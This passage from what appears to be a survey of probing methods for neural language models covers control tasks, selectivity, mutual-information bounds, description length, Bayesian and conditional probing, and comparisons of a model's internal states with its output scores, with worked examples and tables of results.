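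Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity favours weak decoders. They treat probing as estimating mutual information, for which the strongest decoder is best. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that the multi-layer probe often tagged singular proper nouns ending in "-s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, and that the linear probe did so less often. They suspected that the multi-layer probe was combining separate cues into a distinction of its own. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the multi-layer probe makes fewer errors overall and so is less misleading.

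A probe that fails both tasks has a selectivity near zero, so selectivity does not always favour a weaker probe. Hewitt and Liang also ask for high accuracy, and for part-of-speech tags the more selective probe is almost as accurate as the less selective one. The two goals conflict for dependency edges, and Hewitt and Liang give no rule for how much accuracy to trade for selectivity in such cases, so the choice remains a matter of judgement.

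### Does selectivity measure information?

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether high accuracy means that the state encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by splitting up the probe's cross-entropy loss. For a state X and a fact Y,

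loss = H(Y) − I(X; Y) + excess

where the excess is the amount by which the probe falls short of the best possible forecast from X. A low loss can come from a large I(X; Y), which is a property of the state, or from a small excess, which depends on what the probe has learned. The two are different things, so the question is a fair one.

Zhu and Rudzicz then argue that the loss on the control task minus the loss on the real task estimates I(X; Y), apart from constants and the two excess terms. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the state. This fails for labels assigned to word types, because the state usually identifies the word and the word determines the label. Suppose instead that every state identifies its sentence and position, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, and that these settle the real tag. The mutual information then equals the full entropy of the labels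 in both tasks, so it cancels the entropy term and leaves

control loss − real loss = control excess − real excess

Selectivity measured this way would be the same whether Y had one bit of entropy or five, as long as the excesses were the same. It compares how difficult two tasks are for the probe when the state contains everything needed for both.

The experimental evidence that selectivity tracks information is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz compared selectivity with a criterion from Pimentel and colleagues that randomises the states instead of the labels. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations between the two were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. These correlations are weak, but Zhu and Rudzicz describe them as high agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlate about as weakly.

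Similar accuracies can also hide a large difference between the two tasks. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), one multi-layer probe reached 97.5% accuracy on the real task and 91.9% on the control, but encoding the labels given the states took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control.

### An anomaly with prompting

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where two tests of selectivity disagree. Their method has no separate classifier. It adds a sequence of trained vectors, called a prefix, to the input of GPT-2 and reads the answer from the model's own prediction of the next token. They compared this with ordinary probes on part-of-speech tags, using both the trained model and a copy with random weights:

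| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Selectivity | Random: real | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multi-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting is the least selective method when judged by the control task. On the random network, however, it barely beats always choosing the most common tag, which scores 12.6%, so it seems to learn the least by itself. Li and colleagues point out that control accuracy fell for every method when they randomised the network. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network's states as well as the probe's capacity, which contradicts the idea that only the probe can learn a control task.

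Their observation is correct, but it is more a problem for one description of control tasks than for their use, because Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers already relies on control accuracy varying with the state. The random-network test also has a weakness here, because the prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, and randomising them damages the decoder along with the states. Li and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare the prefix to adapter modules interlocked with the model. Prompting may therefore be unable to memorise with random layers even though it can memorise well with trained ones, as its 74.5% on the control task indicates.

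### Controls for other shortcuts

Assigning random labels to word types addresses only one shortcut, and it works only for properties of individual words. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend the method to whole sentences. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a part-of-speech control task for six languages and found positive selectivity at every layer for all except Igbo. They compared the models with random networks instead for news topics, which belong to whole articles, and for names, which can span several words.

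When the shortcut is a phrase, a control task can assign a random label to each phrase. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked 12 properties during the training of two Pythia language models. Some were statistics about pairs or triples of tokens, and for these they gave each distinct pair or triple its own random value.

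In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) designed controls for a shortcut that does not involve words. They took hidden states from chains of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied each state separately into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly, and called the state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly. On average over 25 reasoning tasks, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

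A linear probe then predicted whether a state recovered the answer, on questions it had not seen in training. Its average AUC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. But states early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by decoding a state's position in the chain.

The origin control gives all states at the same position one random label, just as Hewitt and Liang's task gives each word one. It keeps the overall share of recovering states, and a probe can solve it only by recognising the position. Control probes reached an average AUC of 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen, which leaves selectivities of 0.221 and 0.197. Memorising a label for each position therefore does not account for the real probe's score.

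The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the states at each position, so each position's true success rate is the only thing a probe can exploit. The control AUC was 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, with selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263. The real probes must therefore be separating recovering from failed states at the same position. This selectivity was positive for every task in both models, but only slightly for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the probe's AUC was 0.52 and its selectivity was 0.042. Its selectivity against the origin control on those questions was −0.021.

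Mehrafarin and Konstas also applied each probe to the other tasks. The origin control is useless for this, because one task's random labels for positions are unrelated to another's. Against the within-position control, average selectivity fell to 0.145 for Llama and 0.123 for Qwen, so only part of what the probes learned transfers to other tasks.

A probe could also do better by recognising numerals or easy questions, if the answer were recovered more often from states at numerals than at other tokens, or more often on easy questions than on hard ones. Both controls would break the link between these features and recovery, so the probe's gain would count towards selectivity.

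Two other studies also built a control around a suspected shortcut. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probed networks that update a label at every step of a sequence, and swapped whole series of labels between sequences, which preserves any pattern in when labels tend to occur. Control accuracy stayed at the level that position alone allows. On one task with two labels, that level was 50%, while the real probes were almost perfect. *Excess Separability* (2026) tests whether a model has seen a benchmark during training by comparing its states on two sets of questions. Since the sets may also differ in wording, it requires as controls both a random-label task and the strongest classifier that can be built from the sets' surface differences.

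### What a selectivity score is a property of

A selectivity score depends on the decoder, the state and the task, including the task's control. If a researcher reports that a layer has a selectivity of 0.2 for some fact, we can't interpret the number without knowing which probe produced it and which shortcut the control allowed. *Conditional probing* replaces the random labels with a baseline. With context-free word vectors as the baseline, parts of speech remained accessible at deeper layers than researchers had previously thought.

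Even when a probe scores well against a well-chosen control, that does not show that the network uses the fact. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so the property could not help with the models' task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' states. A control task would not detect this problem, because the probe may really be decoding the property from the state, and the control does not test whether any later layer uses it.

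## Probing as information estimation, and how to measure ease of extraction

Under the control-task approach, a powerful decoder is a risk, but Pimentel and colleagues prefer the strongest one available because a bound connects a decoder's loss to mutual information.

### A decoder's loss as a bound on information

Let X be the state, Y the fact and L a decoder's average cross-entropy loss. No decoder can have a lower average loss than H(Y | X), the uncertainty that remains in the fact once the state is known, so

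I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) ≥ H(Y) − L

For English part-of-speech tags, Pimentel and colleagues estimated H(Y) at 3.61 bits, and their decoder had a loss of 0.23 bits on BERT's states. The states therefore carry at least 3.38 bits about the tags, apart from sampling error. A weaker decoder with a loss of 0.5 bits would have given a lower bound of only 3.11 bits. Both bounds would be correct, but the better decoder gives the tighter one, regardless of its size. On this view, a decoder that "learns the task" is using information that was already in the state.

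A probe's loss is a poor measure of information until it is subtracted from the entropy of the labels. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with an example that also works for whole numbers. Let X be a number from 1 to 10, all equally likely. Let Y₁ always be 0, and let Y₂ equal X half the time and 0 otherwise. A decoder can predict Y₁ from X with zero loss, although X carries no information about it. The lowest possible loss on Y₂ is 1 bit, but its entropy is 2.66 bits, so X carries 1.66 bits of information about it.

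### Why BERT's states carry exactly what the sentence carries

BERT computes a sequence of states from each sentence. Pimentel and colleagues assume that it never produces the same state for two different sentences or positions. They reason that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so a coincidence is extremely unlikely. This argument makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, since a network could still map every sentence to the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved injectivity for decoder-only transformers, which do not include BERT.

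If the assumption holds, BERT has an inverse that turns the states back into the sentence. Applying the data processing inequality once to BERT and once to its inverse gives

I(S; Y) ≥ I(BERT(S); Y) ≥ I(BERT⁻¹(BERT(S)); Y) = I(S; Y)

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. BERT's states carry exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does.

The proof does not use BERT's training. *Conditional probing* points out that a function that assigns a unique integer to every sentence has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence.

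Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, so they introduced control functions. A control function c takes the state and computes something simpler from it. In their experiments, it identifies the current word and replaces the state with a fixed vector for that word, which removes the context. The gain is

G = I(X; Y) − I(c(X); Y)

The gain is never negative, by the data processing inequality. It equals the conditional mutual information I(X; Y | c(X)), the information the state X adds about Y for someone who already has the control function's output, c(X).

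Suppose that both decoders are perfect and that c(X) identifies the word W. Since the state identifies the whole sentence, the gain becomes I(S; Y | W), the information that the sentence provides about a word's tag beyond what the word itself provides. This quantity doesn't depend on BERT, so any other injective network, even an untrained one, would have the same gain. Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that perfect probing teaches us about language and not about the network.

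The conclusion follows if probing is meant to estimate mutual information. *Conditional probing* accepts the theorem but rejects that premise, because a network can do useful work by making a property easier to extract. Most of the more recent studies agree. *Before the Choice* (2026) accepts that a deterministic model's states contain no information beyond what is in the input, and examines how the model organises and uses that information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes information content and ease of extraction as "different objects".

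### Results in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues tested a multilingual version of BERT on eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 multi-layer decoders with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest validation loss and measured its loss on test data. One control function replaced each state with a vector from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Besides part-of-speech tags, they predicted dependency labels, which describe how a word relates to the word it attaches to, for example as its subject or object. All the losses and gains below are in bits:

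| Language | Training words | Tag loss, BERT | Tag loss, fastText | Gain, tags | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
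| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

On part-of-speech tags, BERT had a positive estimated gain over fastText in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency labels, the gain was positive in all eleven, but it ranged from below 5% of the labels' entropy in five languages to about 12% in English.

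Pimentel and colleagues interpret this as a small improvement over a simple baseline. The percentages look small partly because they are shares of the full entropy, and knowing the word alone removes most of that entropy. In English, the uncertainty about the dependency label was 1.00 bits with the fastText decoder and 0.45 bits with the BERT decoder, so BERT's states removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained with fastText.

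The negative gains are impossible as true values. They arise because each loss includes the decoder's own shortfall. If e_X is the excess loss of the decoder that reads the states and e_c that of the decoder that reads the control vectors, then

estimated gain = G + e_c − e_X

The estimated gain is negative whenever the decoder for BERT's states falls short of its optimum by more than the other decoder's shortfall plus the true gain. For Turkish tags, the two shortfalls must differ by at least 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. The size of the set cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimated gain was positive in Marathi with about 3,000 training words and negative in Finnish with over 160,000.

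Their other control function shows the same effect more starkly. It gives each word its own arbitrary code, which preserves the word's identity. A fastText vector depends only on the word, so it cannot carry more information about the tag than the code does. Yet the decoder had a lower loss with fastText in all eleven languages, on both tasks. For Basque tags, the loss was 0.29 bits with fastText and 0.80 bits with the arbitrary codes. The decoder cannot infer anything from the arbitrary code of a word it never saw in training, whereas fastText gives related words similar vectors.

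These experiments therefore measured how easily a decoder could learn to extract the tags, although their stated aim was to estimate mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues recognized this problem and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. They warned that counting a decoder's layers would not measure this ease, because a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough.

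### Description length

Voita and Titov made one such proposal in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They asked how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the states. One of their two methods, online coding, works as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver both have the states, and agree on a decoder and a way of training it. Only the sender has the labels.
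2. The sender transmits the first t₀ labels with a code that treats all K possible answers as equally likely, at a cost of log₂ K bits each.
3. Both train the same decoder on the labels sent so far.
4. The sender encodes the next block of labels using that decoder's forecasts. A label to which the decoder gave the probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has all the labels.

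The total is the description length:

L = t₀ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1 | its states)

where pᵢ is the decoder trained on the first i blocks. The sender never has to transmit the decoder's weights, because the receiver can train an identical copy. A decoder that needs many labels before it predicts well still pays for this, because its early forecasts are poor and the labels in those blocks are expensive.

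The example with two inputs shows what this adds to the other measures. The states are again (a, b) or the product ab, and the fact to be decoded is whether a equals b. The decoder is a table that counts how often each answer has occurred with each state, adding one to every count. If a state has appeared m times, always with the same answer, the table gives that answer a probability of (m + 1)/(m + 2). Sending the first m labels for that state one at a time therefore takes log₂(m + 1) bits in total.

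With 100 examples spread evenly, (a, b) has four states with 25 examples each, so encoding the labels takes 4 log₂ 26, or 18.8 bits. The product has two states with 50 examples each, so encoding the labels takes 2 log₂ 51, or 11.3 bits. Both (a, b) and the product have 1 bit of mutual information with the fact and 1 bit of usable information for a table decoder. The labels have a shorter description given the product only because its table has fewer entries to fill.

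If each of the four pairs (a, b) in the example gets a random label, as in a control task, sending the 100 labels still takes 18.8 bits, because a table learns every labelling equally fast. Description length can therefore distinguish real labels from random ones only if the decoder learns the real ones faster.

In Voita and Titov's experiments, the decoders had to memorise which random tag went with each word, so the random tags took many more bits than the real ones. Description length also separated trained networks from randomly initialised ones more clearly than accuracy did. A random network can preserve the identity of every word, so a decoder can eventually learn the real tags from it, but it needs more labels.

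Researchers still use the method. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) reports a compression score (the length of a uniform code divided by the description length) to compare datasets of different sizes. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies online coding to a time-series model and adds a control task whose labels a selective decoder should fail to compress.

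A compression score does not correct for labels that are predictable without the state. If 90% of the answers are "yes", a decoder that ignores the state needs only about 0.47 bits per label in the long run, which gives a compression score of about 2.1 even when the state contains nothing relevant. This problem affects comparisons between tasks, but not between states on the same task.

### Description length and the amount of data

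*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares these measures by plotting a decoder's loss on new data against the number of labels it was trained on. An ordinary probing experiment measures one point on this curve. Description length is the area under the curve up to that point. With unlimited data and a sufficiently powerful decoder, the curve falls to H(Y | X), and subtracting this from H(Y) gives the mutual information. If the decoder must come from a restricted family V, the lowest loss the curve can reach is the V-entropy.

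Two such curves can cross, so the better state may depend on the size of the dataset. Whitney and colleagues found this when they compared the layers of ELMo on part-of-speech tagging. The context-free word vectors had the shortest description length with 461 labelled words, 12% below layer 1, but the longest with 474,838 words, 76% above layer 1.

They propose fixing a target loss ε instead of the amount of data. The ε sample complexity is the number of labels a decoder needs to reach the target, and the surplus description length is the area between the loss curve and the target. With ε = 0.1, the decoder needed about 238,000 words for layer 1 and all 474,838 for layer 2. It never reached the target with the context-free vectors, so their score was only a lower bound. In the two-input example, a table decoder reaches a loss of 0.1 bits after 26 evenly spread examples of ab, or 52 of (a,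 b).

Whitney and colleagues write that the surplus stays bounded as the data grows, while *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* argues that it goes to infinity. The difference comes from the choice of target loss, ε. If ε is the lowest achievable loss, the surplus for a table on ab is 2 log₂(N/2 + 1) after N examples, which grows slowly but without bound. If ε is any higher, the loss curve eventually drops below it and the surplus stops growing.

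The lowest achievable loss is usually unknown. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace it with the loss that the trained model actually achieves on test data:

EDL = description length − n × final test loss

where n is the number of training labels. They developed this excess description length to study whether fine-tuning brings out an ability a language model already has or teaches it a new one. It measures how much the model has learned from the labels that also helps on new examples, so it is close to zero for random labels.

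When the excess is used to measure probing, it has to be read together with the final loss. A linear probe on (a, b) that starts by giving both answers equal probability has a loss of 1 bit, and training cannot reduce it, so the excess is about zero. The excess would also be near zero for a state that made the fact obvious from the start. A low excess can therefore mean either that there was little left to learn or that the decoder was unable to learn the fact.

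### Bayesian mutual information

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell limit the observer's data directly. Their observer is a Bayesian agent, which starts with beliefs about how states and facts are related and updates them after seeing a dataset d_N of N labelled examples. The Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(X → Y | d_N) = H_θ(Y | d_N) − H_θ(Y | X, d_N)

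Each term on the right is the agent's average loss on new examples, the first without the state and the second with it. The agent forecasts from its own beliefs, but the average is over the true distribution, so an agent with false beliefs can have a higher average loss with the state than without it.

In their example, X and Y are independent and uniform, so the state reveals nothing, but the agent starts out believing that they tend to match. With two possible values, it forecasts 1/2 for each value of Y when it cannot see X. When it can, it gives the matching value 2/3 and the other 1/3. The average losses are 1 bit without X and

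−½ log₂(2/3) − ½ log₂(1/3) = 1.085 bits

with it, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. If we averaged over the agent's own beliefs instead, its uncertainty would appear to fall from 1 bit to 0.918, a gain of 0.082 bits.

V-usable information can't be negative, because the best decoder in the family can always ignore the state. The Bayesian agent may not yet have learned when to ignore it, so the agent's information can be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under technical conditions, this information approaches I_V(X → Y) as N grows, where V contains every predictor that the agent initially considered possible. If the true distribution is among them, the limit is the ordinary mutual information.

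In the two-input example, a table on (a, b) fitted to eight examples, two for each pair, assigns the right answer a probability of 3/4, a gain of 0.58 bits over a coin toss. A table on ab fitted to the same data has four examples for each value and assigns the right answer a probability of 5/6, a gain of 0.74 bits. Both gains approach 1 bit with more data.

Reversible processing can also help this agent. In Pimentel and Cotterell's proof, a label depends on how far a number lies from its mean, which the agent doesn't know. Subtracting the mean keeps all the information about the label and spares the agent from estimating the mean, so its forecasts improve.

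Pimentel and Cotterell ran experiments in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, with data ranging from a single example to a whole corpus. They compared BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, with fastText and with random word vectors. When data was scarce, the states of the three large models had negative information about dependency labels, while fastText's vectors had positive information. In English, ALBERT made the most information available once there was enough data. As the data increased, the random vectors slowly caught up with fastText on part-of-speech tags, which is expected if both identify the word.

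The agents in these experiments were only approximately Bayesian. Pimentel and Cotterell could not average over all possible weights of a multi-layer decoder, so they used the single most probable set. Averaging would normally give less confident forecasts from a few examples, so some of the negative values may come from this approximation rather than from the states.

### Conditional probing

A state can also be uninformative to a decoder because it leaves out easily extracted information that is available elsewhere. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* describes an imaginary state that records a word's part of speech only when it differs from the most common one for that word, and is otherwise a vector of zeros. The paper's example sentence uses "record" as both a noun and a verb.

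A probe given only the word gets 75% of the tags right, because it assigns the same tag to both uses of "record", while a probe given only the imaginary state gets 25%. Subtracting the first score from the second gives the state −50 points, although the state contains exactly the information missing from the word. A probe given both gets every tag right, so the state adds 25 points to the word's score.

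*Conditional probing* turns this into a measure. For a baseline B, such as a context-free word vector, it trains one probe on B and the state together, and another on B with zeros in place of the state. The difference between their losses estimates

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X)

The simpler comparison gives one probe only the state X and the other only the baseline B, and estimates H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | X). Pimentel and colleagues' gain has this form. For an unlimited decoder, this difference equals the conditional score whenever the state determines the baseline, because adding B to X then provides no new information. A limited decoder may be unable to recover B from X, and then the conditional score is higher.

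The study used linear probes on ELMo and on RoBERTa's twelve layers, with the context-free input layer as the baseline. The simpler comparison showed part-of-speech information declining in RoBERTa's later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information missing from the input layer persisted much deeper into the network, so the decline had come from information that the input layer already provided. Conditioning reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels but left the pattern unchanged for names and sentiment.

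In ELMo, layer 1 had 0.04 bits more usable information than layer 2 about coarse part-of-speech tags under the simpler comparison, and 0.02 bits more under conditional probing. The smaller gap supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity inflated layer 1's advantage, but conditional probing still ranks layer 1 higher, whereas selectivity ranked layer 2 higher. Whitney and colleagues' sample complexity measure also favours layer 1.

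The difference of 0.02 bits is small enough to be uncertain. In theory, a conditional score cannot be lower than the simpler one, because a probe that sees both inputs can ignore the baseline. But for sentiment in ELMo's layer 1, the conditional estimate was 0.17 bits and the simpler one was 0.18, so errors of about 0.01 bits occur.

A nonlinear probe can compute the property being tested from the baseline and the state together, even when the state alone carries no information about it. If the baseline is a and the state is b, neither alone reveals whether they match. A probe with one hidden layer can combine them, so b has 1 bit of conditional usable information about the match, although the probe computes the match itself. The linear probes in the study cannot compute it.

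The baseline must also contain the shortcut that the researcher wants to exclude. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) instead proposes running the probe in the opposite direction, reconstructing the state from several candidate features to compare how much each contributes.

### When the measures rank two states differently

An example from Whitney and colleagues shows how the measures differ. The input is 1,000 random bits, and the fact to be extracted is whether a hidden selection of at least two of them contains an odd number of 1s. One state is a single bit that matches the answer 90% of the time, and the other is the raw input.

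A linear probe extracts nothing from the raw input, for the same reason that it extracts nothing from (a, b). A decoder that assumes the right kind of rule gets one equation about the hidden selection from each label. Once it has 1,000 independent equations, it can solve for the selection and answer perfectly. The table uses this decoder for description length and Bayesian mutual information, and leaves out the few bits needed to learn how reliable the noisy copy is. All values are in bits, and a shorter description is better.

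| Measure | What the researcher fixes | Noisy copy | Raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Nothing | 0.53 | 1 |
| V-usable information | Linear decoders | 0.53 | 0 |
| Description length | Learning method, 500 labels | 235 | 500 |
| Description length | Learning method, 10,000 labels | 4,690 | 1,000 |
| Bayesian mutual information | Initial beliefs, 500 labels | 0.53 | 0 |
| Bayesian mutual information | Initial beliefs, 10,000 labels | 0.53 | 1 |
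| Conditional V-usable information | Linear decoders, raw input as baseline | 0.53 | 0 |
| Conditional V-usable information | Linear decoders, noisy copy as baseline | 0 | 0 |

The noisy copy scores better when labels are scarce, and the raw input scores better when they are plentiful, provided that the decoder can represent the rule. When the score is description length, the raw input becomes the better of the two after about 2,100 labels. With linear decoders it never does, because they cannot compute the rule however much data they are trained on. Under conditional probing, a state scores zero if it only repeats the baseline.

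All of the measures of ease still require choosing a decoder. *Conditional probing* notes that Voita and Titov's method made results less sensitive to the exact form of the probe, but a researcher using it must still choose a family of probes. In the table, the raw input does well with 10,000 labels only because the decoder already assumes the right kind of rule. A decoder without that assumption might need far more data.

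Whitney and colleagues suggest choosing a measure based on the situation in which someone will use the state. If there will only ever be one fixed-size dataset, ordinary validation accuracy may be enough, and if data is free and unlimited, mutual information may be appropriate. This advice suits an engineer who has to train a new decoder. But training has already fixed the weights of a network's later layers, so they do not learn from labelled examples during a forward pass. A limit on labels therefore describes the outside observer, not the network.

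## The network's later layers as the decoder

A network's later layers also take its states as input, and unlike a probe, they have weights that no researcher chose. If these layers serve as the decoder, the researcher doesn't have to pick a family V or a number of labels. The researcher still has to decide where the downstream computation ends, and different endpoints give different results.

### When later layers treat two states as the same

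Let h be the vectors at all positions of a layer, and let D(h) be the output distribution that the remaining layers compute from them. Two states are equivalent for the network if

D(h) = D(h′)

The definition takes all positions together because attention lets later layers combine them. If D(h) is the view in Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge, the network knows a fact on a run when the fact holds in every run with the same output distribution.

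In the example with two inputs, suppose the next layer computes relu(a + b) and relu(−a − b). The layer after it adds these numbers and subtracts 1. The result equals ab, and the network uses it as the score for the answer "equal". The score for "unequal" is a constant c, and the network picks the answer with the higher score.

| Where the downstream computation ends | States that count as the same | Does the network know whether a equals b? |
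|---|---|---|
| Next layer | (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) | Yes |
| Final scores | Any two with the same product ab | Yes |
| Chosen answer, c = 0 | Any two with the same product ab | Yes |
| Chosen answer, c = −2 | All four | No |
| Later layers that may be retrained | None | Yes |

With c = −2, the network outputs "equal" for every input, because ab is never below −1. The scores still differ between equal and unequal inputs.

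Each fixed stage is a function of the stage before it, so moving the endpoint further downstream can merge classes of states but cannot split them. Retraining the later layers can split merged classes. If only the last layer may change, the classes are those of the next layer's output. If every later layer may change and all are wide enough, they can learn to separate all four states, which restores exact-state knowledge.

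In a language model, the definition based on output distributions has the same problem as comparing exact states, because in exact arithmetic the full list of next-token probabilities seems to identify the prompt. Picking a single token merges states, but it treats an answer with a probability of 51% like one with 99%. A compromise is to measure how well the scores of a few candidate answers predict the truth. This can be compared with predictions from the state that produced the scores and from the answer chosen using them.

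### What the scores retain and the answer loses

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, set out this comparison. Let Z be the correct answer, R the final state at the last position, S the candidate scores computed from R, and Ẑ the candidate with the highest score. By the data processing inequality,

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

The difference between the first two terms is I(Z; R | S), the information about the correct answer that the state contains and the scores lack.

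Researchers often find that a probe gives the right answer where the network gives a wrong one, and it is tempting to conclude that the network lost the information on the way to its output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha have a counterexample. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let R = Z, and let the scores for the two answers be

S = (0, Z − 2)

The network always answers 0, because the second score is −2 or −1, so it is wrong on half the trials. A probe on R is right on all of them, and so is a decoder that reads the second score. The three entropies are 0, 0 and 1 bit, so all the information is lost when the network picks the highest score.

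To test for a loss between R and S, they trained one decoder on the final state and another on the candidate scores. The prompts for Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, listed six pairs of an entity and a task, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity's task. There were 25 candidate tasks in all. The decoders had to work on a prompt template that they had not seen in training. These were the results on trials where the model itself was wrong:

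| Training step | Wrong answers | Accuracy from state | Accuracy from scores | Loss from scores minus loss from state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | 4.7% | 2.6% | −1.81 |
| 143,000 | 193 | 14.0% | 18.1% | −0.01 |

At the later checkpoint, the 95% interval for the difference in loss ran from −0.18 to 0.16, so the state had no detectable advantage. This is only weak evidence that the scores retain everything. Each decoder had only 20 training examples per candidate, and random guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would be right about 17% of the time, so neither decoder decoded the pairs well.

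Probes did much better in another set of 400 trials per checkpoint, where Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the best layer for each checkpoint. The probe identified the correct task in 75 of the model's 330 errors at step 1,000 and in 225 of its 272 errors at the final checkpoint. In 147 of those 225 cases, the model gave the correct task a probability below one in six. As the counterexample shows, even a low score can reveal the answer if it varies with which answer is correct.

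They also tested six models on following a variable's value through a Python program. When a model predicted the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the values present would. But the probe did no better than the model's own scores in any of the six, and the right value often had the model's second-highest score.

### A network that always answers yes

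Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a real network that behaves much like the counterexample. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, 1,200 sets of premises, each with a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid and the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, but the model answered "YES" every time.

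Its choice depends on one number, the margin between the scores for "YES" and "NO". The margin was positive on every trial, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. They did the same for a linear probe on an earlier state:

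| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when restricted to "YES" or "NO" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Adding four worked examples to the small model's prompt moved the average margin to almost exactly zero and raised accuracy to 82%, while largely preserving the order in which the margin ranked the conclusions. So the model already had most of its ability to tell valid from invalid conclusions if equivalence is defined by the scores, and gained that ability through the examples only if equivalence is defined by the chosen answer. Free text is another endpoint, and it loses information too. When the 8B model could write anything, its accuracy fell to 84.8%, mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither answer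 word.

Part of the probe's success came from the plausibility of the conclusions rather than from logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817. But for invalid conclusions that swapped who did what to whom, removing the premises lowered the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592.

The state can also contain information that is missing from the margin. In a task about tracking a position on a grid, the small model again always answered "YES". For paths of two or three steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so a new threshold on the margin could not have recovered all the information available to the probe. For longer paths, both AUCs were close to chance.

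### Hidden factual knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared states with outputs for facts that a model learned in training. They define knowledge relative to a function S that scores a proposed answer to a question q:

K = share of pairs (a, ã) with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)

where a is a correct answer and ã a plausible incorrect one. An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may use its states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks answers better than every external score, by more than a set margin.

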